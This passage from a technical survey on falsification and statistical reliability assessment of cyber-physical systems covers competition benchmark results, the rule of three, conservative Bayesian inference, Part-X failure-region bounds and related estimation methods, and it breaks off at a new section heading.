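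The 2025 competition introduced five such models, SB1 to SB5. At least one tool found violations in four of them. On SB1, one entry found a violation in three of ten runs, with a recorded average of 7,000 simulations, so most or all of the ten would have found nothing at the usual cut-off of 1,500. No tool found a violation of SB2's requirement in 2025 or 2026. A trained network only approximates its training data, so the trained model may not contain a violation that the designer intended. Clean results on SB2 therefore can't be counted as misses until someone runs an input that violates the requirement.

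### What the success rates leave out

A requirement that no one can violate does little to help organizers compare tools, so benchmark sets tend to fill up with systems that do fail. The competition's figures therefore give the chance that a search finds a violation when one exists. An engineer with a clean result wants the chance that a violation exists when the search has found none, which also depends on how common faulty systems are. Suppose a search finds an existing violation 80 per cent of the time and never reports a false one. If half of the systems it tests are faulty, 17 per cent of those with a clean result are faulty. The figure is 2 per cent if one system in ten is faulty and 64 per cent if nine in ten are.

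Teams also tune their tools to the benchmarks. ATheNA's developers wrote a separate score for each requirement. FlexiFal searches with the help of a decision tree, and its team chose two of its settings by trial and error, making them as small as possible "while ensuring successful falsification". That kind of tuning requires a known violation. If a search finds nothing on a new system that has never failed, nobody can tell whether the search was badly tuned or the design is safe, so the published success rates are probably higher than the same tools would achieve on such a system.

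Some of the reported violations are doubtful. In 2026 Part-X, a tool that also puts confidence bounds on the size of the failure region, reported violations of the fuel-control requirement AFC27 in all ten runs, and the checker confirmed none. Other disagreements had harmless causes. ARIsTEO and ATheNA had used throttle angles just under the forbidden value of 61.2 degrees, and the file format rounded them up to 61.2. In 2025 the checker rejected several counterexamples for the magnet that Khandait and colleagues then confirmed by hand. The checker's developer had left the competition, and no one had time to find the error. A search that finds nothing counts as a miss only if a genuine counterexample exists, so these disputes also affect the measured miss rates.

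### Measuring the sensitivity of a campaign

An optimization-based search that fails yields very little information, which *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020) calls a big problem with the approach. The paper's method, used by the tool FalCAuN, learns a simplified state machine of the system as it searches. If the search finds no violation, the state machine is still available and may help explain why the search failed.

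A simpler remedy is to run searches that work differently. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) make this case for the algorithms FlexiFal can use to attack neural networks, arguing that their strengths are complementary. Repeating one search helps only if its misses are due to chance. ForeSee succeeded on AT1 in eight of ten runs, and at that rate three independent runs would all miss less than 1 per cent of the time. On CC2, ten runs of ForeSee found no violation, while a random search of 100 simulations, under 7 per cent of one full run, would almost certainly have found one. How much the tools differ matters more than how many there are. On AT1, random sampling, ARIsTEO and ATheNA together did no better than any one of them alone.

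A team can also directly measure how well its campaign finds violations by planting faults. It changes the model or the requirement so that a violation exists, confirms this by running one violating input, and then runs the campaign with its usual budget and no information about that input. In AT1, full throttle takes the car to 120.2 miles per hour, so the model violates a limit of 115, 118 or 119.9. If the search finds the violation at 115 but not at 119.9, its failure to find one at the real limit is weak evidence against a violation by a few tenths of a mile per hour. Changes to the controller, such as a delayed gear change or a sensor reading with the wrong sign, test whether the search finds other kinds of failure. If the campaign finds 14 of 20 planted faults, reporting that figure alongside "no counterexample found" makes the result far more informative.

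The 70 per cent applies to faults like the planted ones. People tend to plant faults they can imagine, and those may be easier to find than faults that survived design reviews and earlier tests. The team has to finalize the search settings before it plants any faults, or it will tune the campaign to them, as competitors tune theirs to the benchmarks.

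## Statistical theory: what random tests without a failure can bound

Planted faults show how well a campaign finds the kinds of failure its testers thought of. Random testing can also bound how often unforeseen failures occur, as long as the tests resemble real use. The tester draws each test independently from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations the system will meet in service. If no test fails, a short calculation gives an upper limit on the probability of failure.

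### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly drawn test fails. As with random sampling of a failure region, $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The tester looks for the values of $p$ that would allow such a clean record at most 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 .$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the inequality holds when $p$ is at least about $-\ln(0.05)/n$, or $2.996/n$. The tester rejects these values and concludes, with 95 per cent confidence, that $p$ is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

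Uniform random sampling found no violation of AT1 in 15,000 runs across its ten attempts in the 2026 competition. The rule of three gives $p < 3/15{,}000$, so the failure region probably fills less than 0.02 per cent of the sampled space. Full throttle is nevertheless a counterexample, and the real failure region may be thousands of times smaller than this limit. More runs without a violation would lower the limit, but no finite number would bring it to zero.

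Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the 95 per cent means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a clean record of this length would occur at most 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on how plausible each rate was before the tests, so it need not be 95 per cent. The rule also requires random tests, so 1,500 clean runs of a guided search don't show that $p$ is below 0.2 per cent.

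### Failures too rare to test for

For moderate targets, the rule requires a practical amount of testing. If a reactor's protection system may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, 30,000 tests without a failure are enough. Fatal road accidents are far rarer. Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years.

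Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, their fatality rate could still have been as high as 230 per 100 million miles, over 200 times the human average. The requirement of 275 million miles to show a rate no higher than the human average applies only if nobody dies. One death would raise it to about 435 million. Estimating a rate near the human average to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common, with 77 reported per 100 million miles for human drivers. By the same rule, about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher.

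A common target for critical aircraft systems is $10^{-9}$ failures per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one test rig or 340 years on a thousand. Western aviation regulators therefore assess how developers built the software and don't ask for a measured failure rate.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the possible ways around this problem. They considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take on average about 1.14 million years to appear on one test rig, and 114 years on 10,000. Faster testing helps if the system rarely receives an input. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test,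 the expected wait on one rig falls to 1.3 years. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't run much faster than real time.

Another approach is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six corrections. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in $10^{14}$ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. A third approach is to have separate teams write versions of the program and take a majority vote of the versions' outputs. Two versions that each fail with probability $10^{-5}$ would fail together with probability $10^{-10}$ if their failures were independent. But to check independence at that level, testers would have to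 measure joint failures, which are as rare as the failures they already couldn't measure.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, restate the core argument that a system can fall short of such a requirement and still be good enough to pass any feasible test. If the target is $10^{-9}$ failures per hour and the true rate is $10^{-7}$, a hundred times too high, the system still has a 99 per cent chance of running for 100,000 hours, more than eleven years, without a failure.

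### Why prior beliefs dominate a clean record

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that any grounds for trusting such systems have to include more than testing. Bayesian inference offers a way to combine test results with other evidence. The assessor expresses what is known before the tests as a probability distribution over $p$, called the prior, which can draw on design reviews, proofs about components and experience with similar systems. The assessor then multiplies the prior by $(1-p)^n$, the probability of the clean record for each $p$, and rescales the result to get the posterior, which describes what the assessor should believe after the tests.

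A clean record hardly distinguishes between low failure rates. A system with $p = 10^{-6}$ passes 15,000 tests with probability 98.5 per cent, and one with $p = 10^{-9}$ passes them almost certainly. An assessor who thought the higher rate three times as likely as the lower one before the tests will think nearly the same afterwards. A single failure would be far more informative, because it is about a thousand times as likely at the higher rate.

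Even priors that are meant to be neutral lead to different answers from the same evidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues compare two of them on the fatality target. A uniform prior, which treats all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, gives practically the same 275 million miles as Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The Jeffreys prior, which regulatory guidance also suggests, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and reduces the requirement to about 176 million.

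The prior matters even more for predictions. With a uniform prior, the probability that $m$ further tests will pass after $n$ clean ones is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

This probability of running without failure is about one half for a future period as long as the past one, and about 1 per cent for a period a hundred times as long. An assessor who is confident about the longer period must therefore have been largely confident before the tests. Littlewood accordingly describes the reliability levels that anyone can claim on scientific grounds as "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

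### Taking the worst defensible prior

Few assessors can justify a complete distribution over failure rates, but many can defend a single statement such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a thousand". In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced a method that requires only such a statement, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. It considers every prior consistent with that statement and reports the result from the least favourable one.

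Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the fatality target. Their assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car is at least a hundred times safer than the average human driver, which means at most $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ deaths per mile. The least favourable prior places this 90 per cent exactly at that rate and the other 10 per cent just above the human rate of $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, where an unacceptable car is most likely to record no deaths.

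The odds that the car is acceptable therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. Each clean mile multiplies the odds by about $e^{1.08 \times 10^{-8}}$, the ratio of the two cars' chances of getting through it. The required distance is

$$n = \frac{\ln(19/9)}{1.08 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 69 \text{ million miles},$$

a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the assessor's prior confidence is only 10 per cent, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the distance rises to 476 million miles. The saving therefore comes entirely from the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system, which engineers can verify by conventional means, might justify strong prior confidence in a car whose main driving software relies on machine learning. However long the test, this prior can't support a claim that the rate is below $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$.

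### The probability of perfection

For a simple system, the assessor may be able to say something stronger, namely that it has no relevant fault and will never fail. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, from 2018, gives the example of an assessor who is 80 per cent confident that a robot will have no catastrophic failure in a particular unsafe state. Let $t$ be this prior probability of perfection, and let the remaining $1-t$ be spread over the positive values of $p$ in any way at all. After $n$ clean tests, the expected probability that the next one fails is

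$$\frac{(1-t)\,E[\,p(1-p)^n\,]}{t + (1-t)\,E[\,(1-p)^n\,]},$$

where $E$ is the average over the unknown positive values. The denominator is at least $t$. In the numerator, $p(1-p)^n$ is largest at $p = 1/(n+1)$ and never exceeds $1/(en)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. A system with a much higher failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower rate poses little danger on the next test. Whatever the unknown values are, the expected failure probability is therefore at most

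$$\frac{1-t}{t \cdot e \cdot n}.$$

With $t = 0.9$ and 15,000 clean tests, the limit is $0.1/(0.9 \times 2.718 \times 15{,}000)$, or about 2.7 in a million. With $t = 0.5$ it is 25 in a million, and with $t = 0.99$ about 0.25 in a million. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the limit as much as running 99 times as many tests. With $t = 0.9$, a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour would take 41 million clean hours, which is over 4,600 years on one rig. The rule of three requires far more, 3 billion hours, but it gives a 95 per cent bound, whereas this method limits an average.

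If the imperfect systems all have extremely low failure rates, they pass the tests almost as reliably as a perfect one, so a series of tests without a failure leaves the probability of perfection close to $t$. An assessor who gave the AT1 model a 90 per cent chance of meeting its requirement would have been wrong, and 15,000 random runs without a failure would not have corrected the mistake.

The value of $t$ therefore needs separate evidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest starting from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults in long service. Past mistakes are a reason for caution. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket. Bishop, Povyakalo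 and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where assessments made before operation were badly wrong. A substantial probability of perfection is hard to defend for a controller that relies on machine learning to drive in traffic.

An assessor also has to find a new worst prior for each claim. In the road example, the worst prior puts the bad cars just above the rate the assessor wants to rule out, while for the expected failure probability it puts them near $1/(n+1)$. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst case for another claim, that the software will handle a given number of future demands without failing. They stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, body of evidence and statistical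 model.

### Tests that are not independent

All these calculations multiply the probabilities of separate tests, which is correct only if the tests are independent. A tester can meet this condition by drawing fresh random inputs for a simulator that restarts for each test. Successive miles on a road are less independent because they share weather, traffic and the driver's route. Salako and Zhao (2024), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied an assessor who suspects that outcomes come in streaks, and found that more tests without a failure can eventually lower confidence.

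In an invented example, an assessor begins with a 75 per cent chance that the system fails independently in one test per 100,000 on average, which would be acceptable, and a 20 per cent chance that it fails independently in one per 10,000, which would be too often. The assessor gives the remaining 5 per cent to a system that also has a failure probability of one in 10,000, but whose tests all have the same outcome. That system has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing every test, however many are run.

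| Clean tests | Confidence that the system is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 40,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 500,000 | 9% |

The first 40,000 tests without a failure make it implausible that the tests are independent and the system is unreliable. After that, even an acceptable system should start to fail occasionally if the tests are independent, so the continued absence of failures favours the explanation that they are not. For example, the tests might all be unrepresentatively easy, or the monitor might be missing failures.

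The decline doesn't happen if the system may be perfect, because a perfect system would also produce an endless clean record. Salako and Zhao show that confidence then approaches a limit below 100 per cent. With a 70 per cent prior probability of perfection and a 10 per cent probability of positive correlation, their formula gives a limit of about 87.5 per cent. More tests of the same kind can't raise confidence above that limit, so the assessor would need evidence about whether the tests are independent.

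In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found the same rise and fall for a monitor that decides whether to override a car's driving software. Their results stayed close to those of the independent model for longer when there was less doubt about independence. A modest number of tests can therefore remain informative even if the tests aren't quite independent.

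### A different profile or a different version

Random tests without a failure limit the failure probability under the distribution that produced the tests. If no situation is more than $c$ times as frequent in service as in testing, the failure probability in service is at most $c$ times that in testing, and the rule-of-three limit rises from $3/n$ to $3c/n$. With $c = 10$, the limit from 15,000 tests rises from 0.02 to 0.2 per cent. If the tests never include a situation that occurs in service, no value of $c$ is large enough, and the tests give no limit for service.

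On AT1, a uniform draw almost never produces twenty seconds of nearly full throttle without braking, but a driver joining a motorway might. If one journey in 500 began that way, the failure probability in service would be 0.2 per cent, ten times the limit from the uniform tests. That limit would still be correct, but only for pedal inputs drawn from the uniform distribution.

A software update also means that the test record describes an earlier version of the system. Restarting the count from zero is cautious, but a developer who updates a car every few months would then never accumulate 275 million miles on one version. Counting all the earlier miles in full assumes that no update made anything worse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues showed how to give the earlier miles partial credit, based on how confident the assessor is that the new version, or the new environment, is at least as safe as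 the old.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through a case in which the same car is driven in a different season. Adverse situations make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, so the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car is no less safe in summer than in winter. For each season, the assessor is also 80 per cent confident that the car fails in at most one situation in 10,000. The assessor wants to support the claim that the car fails in at most one situation in 1,000 in summer.

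After 200 clean summer tests, the worst-case confidence in this claim is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean tests from the previous winter raises it to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 extra summer tests would. In this example, each winter test is therefore worth about an eighth of a summer test on average, and the benefit levels off as more winter tests are added. The result depends heavily on the 90 per cent judgement, which would be harder to justify for a retrained neural network than for a change of season. Developers can use weather records to compare seasons, but those records don't measure a new network's weaknesses.

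### Earning confidence in stages

A developer can't show before launch that a fleet will be safe for its whole life, but may be able to support a claim about the first few months. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, from 2014, describes this reasoning for aircraft. The Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights by then, whereas flight tests before certification might number about a thousand. That is too few to support a prediction for the aircraft type's whole life, but may be enough for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months pass safely, they become evidence for the next six.

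In their 2022 paper on this approach, Bishop and colleagues calculate how far ahead a clean record can reach. They again start from a prior probability of perfection $t$ and assume the worst about everything else. Suppose that the planned operation is $k$ times as long as the clean past, and that an imperfect system had a probability $u$ of surviving that past. The probability of at least one accident in the planned operation is then

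$$\frac{(1-t)(u - u^{k+1})}{t + (1-t)u}.$$

The worst $u$ belongs to a system good enough to have a fair chance of a clean past but bad enough to be likely to fail later. For $t = 0.9$ and $k = 5$, it is about 0.7, and the probability of an accident is 6 per cent. Bishop and colleagues tabulate the prior confidence in perfection that an assessor needs in order to be 95 per cent confident of no accident:

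| Planned operation as a multiple of the clean past | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

The clean record provides much of the assessor's confidence in a short extension, but for a hundredfold extension the assessor needs almost as much confidence before seeing the record as afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point.

A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. With $k = 5$ and a constant number of vehicles, one safe year supports five more. If new vehicles join at a constant rate, that year supports only about a year and a half more. Suppose instead that five vehicles run safely for two years and the factory then starts adding ten a month. The period covered by the 95 per cent confidence drops to about 10 months. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below 15.4 months. The developer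 can therefore control the risk by slowing production.

This works best for machines that do limited tasks in controlled places, such as a driverless truck in a mine, where a simple safety system might plausibly be free of faults. For ordinary driverless cars, Bishop and colleagues restrict it to the first test vehicles, for which a very low accident rate has nearly the same effect as zero. The first stage always rests on prior confidence alone, so if that confidence is misplaced, people in and around the first vehicles bear the risk.

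The calculation no longer applies after one accident, because the accident proves that the system isn't perfect. Methods that allow for some failures can rebuild confidence, but the result depends on what the operators recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2026) distinguish a monitor's false alarms from its missed hazards. As long as neither occurs, recording them separately doesn't change how many clean decisions the assessor needs. After one failure, if the assessor only counts failures, a finite number of further clean decisions restores 95 per cent confidence. But if the assessor takes the type of failure into account and can't rule out that one type is almost impossible, the worst-case confidence falls to zero and no amount of further clean operation restores it.

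## Probability estimates from searches that choose their own tests

The rule of three applies only to random tests, and most falsification tools don't test at random. An optimizer uses the results so far to choose its next input, so its tests depend on one another and cluster where it predicts low robustness.

Suppose a search tries one random input and spends its other 1,499 simulations on small variations of it. If the failure region fills a tenth of the space, in one corner, the search will find no failures about 90 per cent of the time. With 1,500 independent random tests, the probability of finding none would be about $2 \times 10^{-69}$. The search's 1,500 simulations therefore provide little more evidence about the whole space than a single random test.

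A guided search can also provide much stronger evidence than the same number of random tests. On AT1, CRLFal quickly found a violation that 15,000 random simulations missed. The number of tests therefore has no fixed statistical meaning, which Pedrielli and colleagues attribute to the selective sampling that makes these searches fast. To estimate a probability from such a search, a tester needs additional assumptions about the robustness function or how the search picks its inputs.

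### How Part-X estimates the failure region

Pedrielli and colleagues designed Part-X to estimate how much of the parameter space leads to a violation, even when the search finds none. It uses a Gaussian process, a surrogate model that gives each untested input $x$ a predicted robustness $\hat f(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$. The prediction matches the simulator exactly at tested inputs, and the standard deviation grows with distance from them.

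Part-X starts with the whole space as a single region. In the settings that Khandait and colleagues list for the competition, it runs 20 simulations spread evenly over the region and 20 more that an optimizer picks in search of low robustness. It fits a Gaussian process to the results and estimates the lowest and highest plausible robustness in the region,

$$\min_x\,[\hat f(x) - 1.96\,s(x)] \quad\text{and}\quad \max_x\,[\hat f(x) + 1.96\,s(x)],$$

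from 20 rounds of 500 predictions, which need no simulation. If the lowest plausible value is above zero, Part-X classifies the region as satisfying the requirement. If the highest is below zero, it classifies the region as violating. Otherwise it cuts the region in half along a randomly chosen dimension and repeats the procedure in each half.

Part-X still runs some simulations in classified regions, mostly where the model gives a higher chance of a violation, and reopens a region if the new results contradict its label. The algorithm stops after 2,000 simulations, or earlier if every region has a label or is too small to cut. It then estimates the volume of the failure region as the total volume where a chosen quantile of the predicted robustness is below zero.

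Part-X allows robustness to jump between regions as long as it is smooth within each one. Its error analysis also assumes that the space is closed and bounded, that robustness is bounded, and that the first simulations in a region produce a model that passes cross-validation, a check on how well it predicts runs left out of the fitting. The most demanding assumption is that the tester already knows how quickly the correlation between robustness values at two inputs falls with distance. In practice, Part-X has to estimate that rate from the same few runs.

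Even under these assumptions, the proven guarantee is modest. It builds on a general theorem about random samples, which limits the error rate in a region with $n$ runs, at 95 per cent confidence, to at best

$$\frac{\ln 20 + 2\ln n + 1}{n}.$$

The figure is 28 per cent with 40 runs, and would be about 1 per cent if all 2,000 runs fell in one region. Part-X also picks many of its runs with an optimizer, so they aren't a random sample.

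### Results in three dimensions and in forty

Part-X performed well on a small problem. Pedrielli and colleagues applied it to an automatic system that stops an F-16 from hitting the ground, with the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw as the only parameters. They repeated each campaign 50 times, with up to 5,000 simulations per repetition. For a starting altitude of 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated the failure region at 0.0687 per cent of the space, compared with 0.0679 per cent from 250,000 random simulations. At 2,338.4 feet, the random simulations found no violation, but four of the 50 Part-X campaigns did. At 2,338.5 feet, no simulation failed, and Part-X reported bounds of 0 to 0.0009 per cent, which did not rule out a small failure region.

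The competition problems have more parameters. Khandait and colleagues report 95 per cent bounds from Part-X for most of the requirements. *ARCH-COMP 2022* (Ernst 2022) had already published almost all of these figures. Random sampling can be used to check these bounds. If it takes 74 simulations on average to find a violation, about one input in 74 violates the requirement. The table compares such estimates with the Part-X bounds in the fixed input format.

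| Requirement | Violating share, from random sampling | Part-X's 95% bounds |
|---|---|---|
| AT2: engine speed | 5.3% | 11.6% to 27.7% |
| AT52: staying in second gear | 1.3% | 0 to 0 |
| AT54: staying in fourth gear | 2.1% | 0 to 7.7% |
| AT6b: speed while engine speed is low | 0.2% | 3.4% to 19.7% |
| CC5: conditional rule on two gaps | 2.7% | 20.9% to 59.0% |
| CCx: all four gaps between cars stay above 7.5 | about 0.07% | 0 to 0 |
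| CC4: the last gap regularly stays at 8 or more for 5 s | none found in 15,000 runs | 0 to 0 |

On CC4, Part-X found no violation and gave an upper bound of zero, but ForeSee and CRLFal each found violations in eight of ten runs. By the rule of three, the failure region is probably less than 0.02 per cent of the space, so a small positive bound could have been correct. On CCx, Part-X found violations in all ten runs and still gave an upper bound of zero. AT52 is the worst case, because Part-X again found violations in all ten runs and more than 1 per cent of the space violates the requirement.

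Part-X usually errs by overestimating the probability of a violation. For 14 requirements, random sampling found a violation in all ten attempts and the competition's checker also confirmed Part-X's violations. The random estimate lies inside the Part-X bounds for only two of these requirements. For ten, the bounds are too high by more than chance can explain, probably because the volume includes places where the model merely can't rule out a violation. An overestimate is the safer mistake, but an engineer who sees "0 to 0" can't tell that the method has underestimated the probability in this case.

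Like Ernst four years earlier, Khandait and colleagues explicitly decline to analyse these results in depth. In the 2023 journal version of their paper, Pedrielli and colleagues present Part-X as providing formal performance guarantees. On this evidence, its bounds don't qualify as guarantees for problems as large as the competition's.

### How a smooth model arrives at zero

A Gaussian process estimates from the data how much robustness varies. If all 20 runs in a region have a robustness of 0.5, as can happen with requirements about gears, the standard formula gives a variance of zero. The model then predicts 0.5 everywhere with no uncertainty, and Part-X labels the region as satisfying even if a narrow strip between the tested inputs violates the requirement. This may have happened on AT52.

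The car-following problems have 40 dimensions, one for each of 20 throttle and 20 brake settings. Cutting each dimension once would create over a trillion regions, but 2,000 simulations allow at most 100 searches of 20 runs. Each model therefore has to describe an enormous region from a few dozen points.

This could also explain an estimated volume of zero after a confirmed violation. Suppose the model predicts violations only within a tenth of the range on either side of the known counterexample, in each of the 40 dimensions. That neighbourhood fills $0.2^{40}$, about $10^{-28}$, of the space. If Part-X estimates the volume from 10,000 predictions at random points, almost certainly none will fall in that neighbourhood.

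Repeating the method doesn't reveal errors of this kind. Pedrielli and colleagues calculated the F-16 bounds from the spread of the 50 repetitions, which measures how closely the repetitions match. On one of their two-parameter test functions, repeated estimates of the violating area averaged 17.65 with a standard error of 0.000015, while random sampling gave 17.03 with a sampling error of about 0.1. The repeated estimates were nearly identical, but probably about 4 per cent too high. If the competition's bounds were also calculated from the spread of repetitions, "0 to 0" means only that every repetition produced zero.

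### A confidence that no counterexample exists

A Gaussian process can also assess a finished search by any tool. The analyst fits the process to all the tested inputs and their robustness values, then looks for untested inputs with the lowest plausible robustness, $\hat f(x) - 1.96\,s(x)$. The confidence is the model's probability that robustness is positive at all of these inputs. The calculation has to include correlations between inputs. Two inputs that are each 95 per cent likely to pass have a 90 per cent chance of both passing if they are independent, and a 95 per cent chance if they always pass or fail together.

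This measure depends on where the tests were. A greedy search that stays near one local minimum leaves high uncertainty over large areas, so it can give less confidence than the same number of random tests. But the analyst computes the joint probability of safety for only a finite set of inputs, and adding another input cannot raise it. So even if the model is right, the reported confidence is at least as high as the model's probability that the whole space is safe.

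Confidence can also fall as passing tests accumulate. Suppose the untested input most likely to be a violation has a predicted robustness of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, which implies a 0.04 per cent chance of violation. A new test nearby passes, but with unexpectedly low robustness. The refitted model predicts 6 with a standard deviation of 4, and the chance rises to 6.7 per cent. It rises because the new result lowers the prediction and shows that robustness varies more than the earlier data suggested.

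Code coverage can't fall in this way, because the list of things to cover is fixed in advance. It is reasonable for confidence to fall, but this makes the measure a risky stopping rule, because a team that stops as soon as confidence passes 95 per cent may stop just before the test that would have lowered it. The measure also assumes that nearby inputs have similar robustness, which can be false around a gear change.

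*A Robustness-Based Confidence Measure for Hybrid System Falsification* (Takisaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines confidence by coverage of the input space. The measure depends on how far the search explored the whole space and how thoroughly it examined areas where robustness was low. The paper reports that the measure gives reasonable values on standard benchmarks and distinguishes between requirements. These results support using it to decide which requirement needs more simulations. To read a score of 95 per cent as the probability that a system has no counterexample, one would also have to know that about one in twenty systems with that score contains one.

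### Estimates with other assumptions

Conformal prediction doesn't need a correct surrogate. The tester fits any surrogate, draws fresh random inputs, for example 99, and records how much the surrogate overestimates the robustness of each. Let $e$ be the 95th smallest of these 99 errors. For one more random input, the true robustness is at least the prediction minus $e$ with probability at least 95 per cent, averaged over the possible samples. If every prediction in the space exceeds $e$, the next random input therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of passing.

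The fresh inputs and the next input have to come from the same distribution, so inputs chosen by a guided search can't replace the fresh ones. Higher probabilities need more runs, with at least 999 for 99.9 per cent, so the method can't rule out very rare failures with few runs. Pedrielli and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Fan, Qin and Deshmukh that applies conformal regression to one region at a time and then keeps, discards or divides that region. Pedrielli's group objects that the tester has to choose the sampling distribution beforehand, although the guarantee would have no clear meaning without one.

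Importance sampling tests dangerous inputs more often and then corrects for this by weighting the failures. If inputs occur in use with density $p(x)$ and the tester draws them with density $q(x)$, each failure has weight $p(x)/q(x)$. The tester must know $q$, and $q$ must be positive wherever a failure can occur. Once some failures have appeared, the weights make estimates of rare failures much more precise. If no test fails, the estimate is zero however badly the tester chose $q$. The tester can avoid relying on that zero by drawing each test with equal probability from $p$ or from a fixed distribution that favours dangerous inputs. Then $p/q$ never exceeds 2, and 1,500 tests without a failure limit the failure probability in use to $6/1{,}500$, or 0.4 per cent.

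Another rare-event method, multilevel splitting, approaches the failure through a series of more common events. With robustness $\rho$, one can write

$$P(\rho<0) = P(\rho<20)\;P(\rho<10 \mid \rho<20)\;P(\rho<0 \mid \rho<10).$$

A search with six stages of 1,000 runs each can estimate a failure probability of one in a million if the probability of reaching each stage from the one before is one tenth. Each stage generates new runs from those that reached the previous stage. This works if low robustness leads towards the failure and the runs at each stage represent all the inputs that reach it. If the runs all end up in a region where robustness is low but no failure occurs, the estimate will be too low.

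Good–Turing estimation estimates the probability that the next random test shows a new kind of behaviour as $f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once in $n$ random tests. If no test has failed, a failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so this figure is also a rough ceiling on the failure probability, known as the residual risk. For example, if 1,500 random drives of the transmission model produce six gear sequences that occur only once, the estimate is 0.4 per cent. The ceiling isn't guaranteed, because the estimate is zero when no sequence occurs exactly once, even though a rare failure may remain.

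The estimate is useful in fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and make variations of them, which changes the distribution of inputs during the campaign. The resulting error is called adaptive bias. For example, suppose a fuzzer's first 999,999 inputs fail a file-format check and show only familiar behaviour, and the millionth passes the check. Only one behaviour has now appeared exactly once, so the estimate is one in a million. But the fuzzer will now vary the successful input, and perhaps one variation in 100 will reach new code. The estimate is then 10,000 times too low, because it describes a distribution that the fuzzer no longer uses.

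### A separate random sample

A team can use the guided search to find violations and estimate the probability from a separate random sample. After the search ends, the team freezes the model, the requirement and the parameter ranges. It chooses the number of tests and an input distribution (the operational profile, if the claim is about failures in service), then draws every input from that distribution, independently of the search results.

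A team that can run 1,500 simulations might use 1,000 for the search and 500 for a random sample. If neither finds a violation, the rule of three applied to the 500 gives an upper limit of 0.6 per cent on the probability of a violation. The team can report this limit alongside the lowest robustness from the search. The limit is valid regardless of the shape of the robustness function or the quality of the optimizer. A limit of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 random tests, so the method is slow when each simulation takes hours.

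The sample can also test a surrogate's estimates. On AT52, 300 random simulations would have had a 98 per cent chance of finding a violation, which would have disproved the upper bound of zero. Comparing predicted with actual robustness on the same runs can expose a poor model even if no run fails.

The team has to set the sample size in advance and report every result. A random test that fails is a counterexample like any other. Engineers who then repair the system need a new sample, because the old one has influenced the design.

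## Coverage measures and whether they predict missed faults

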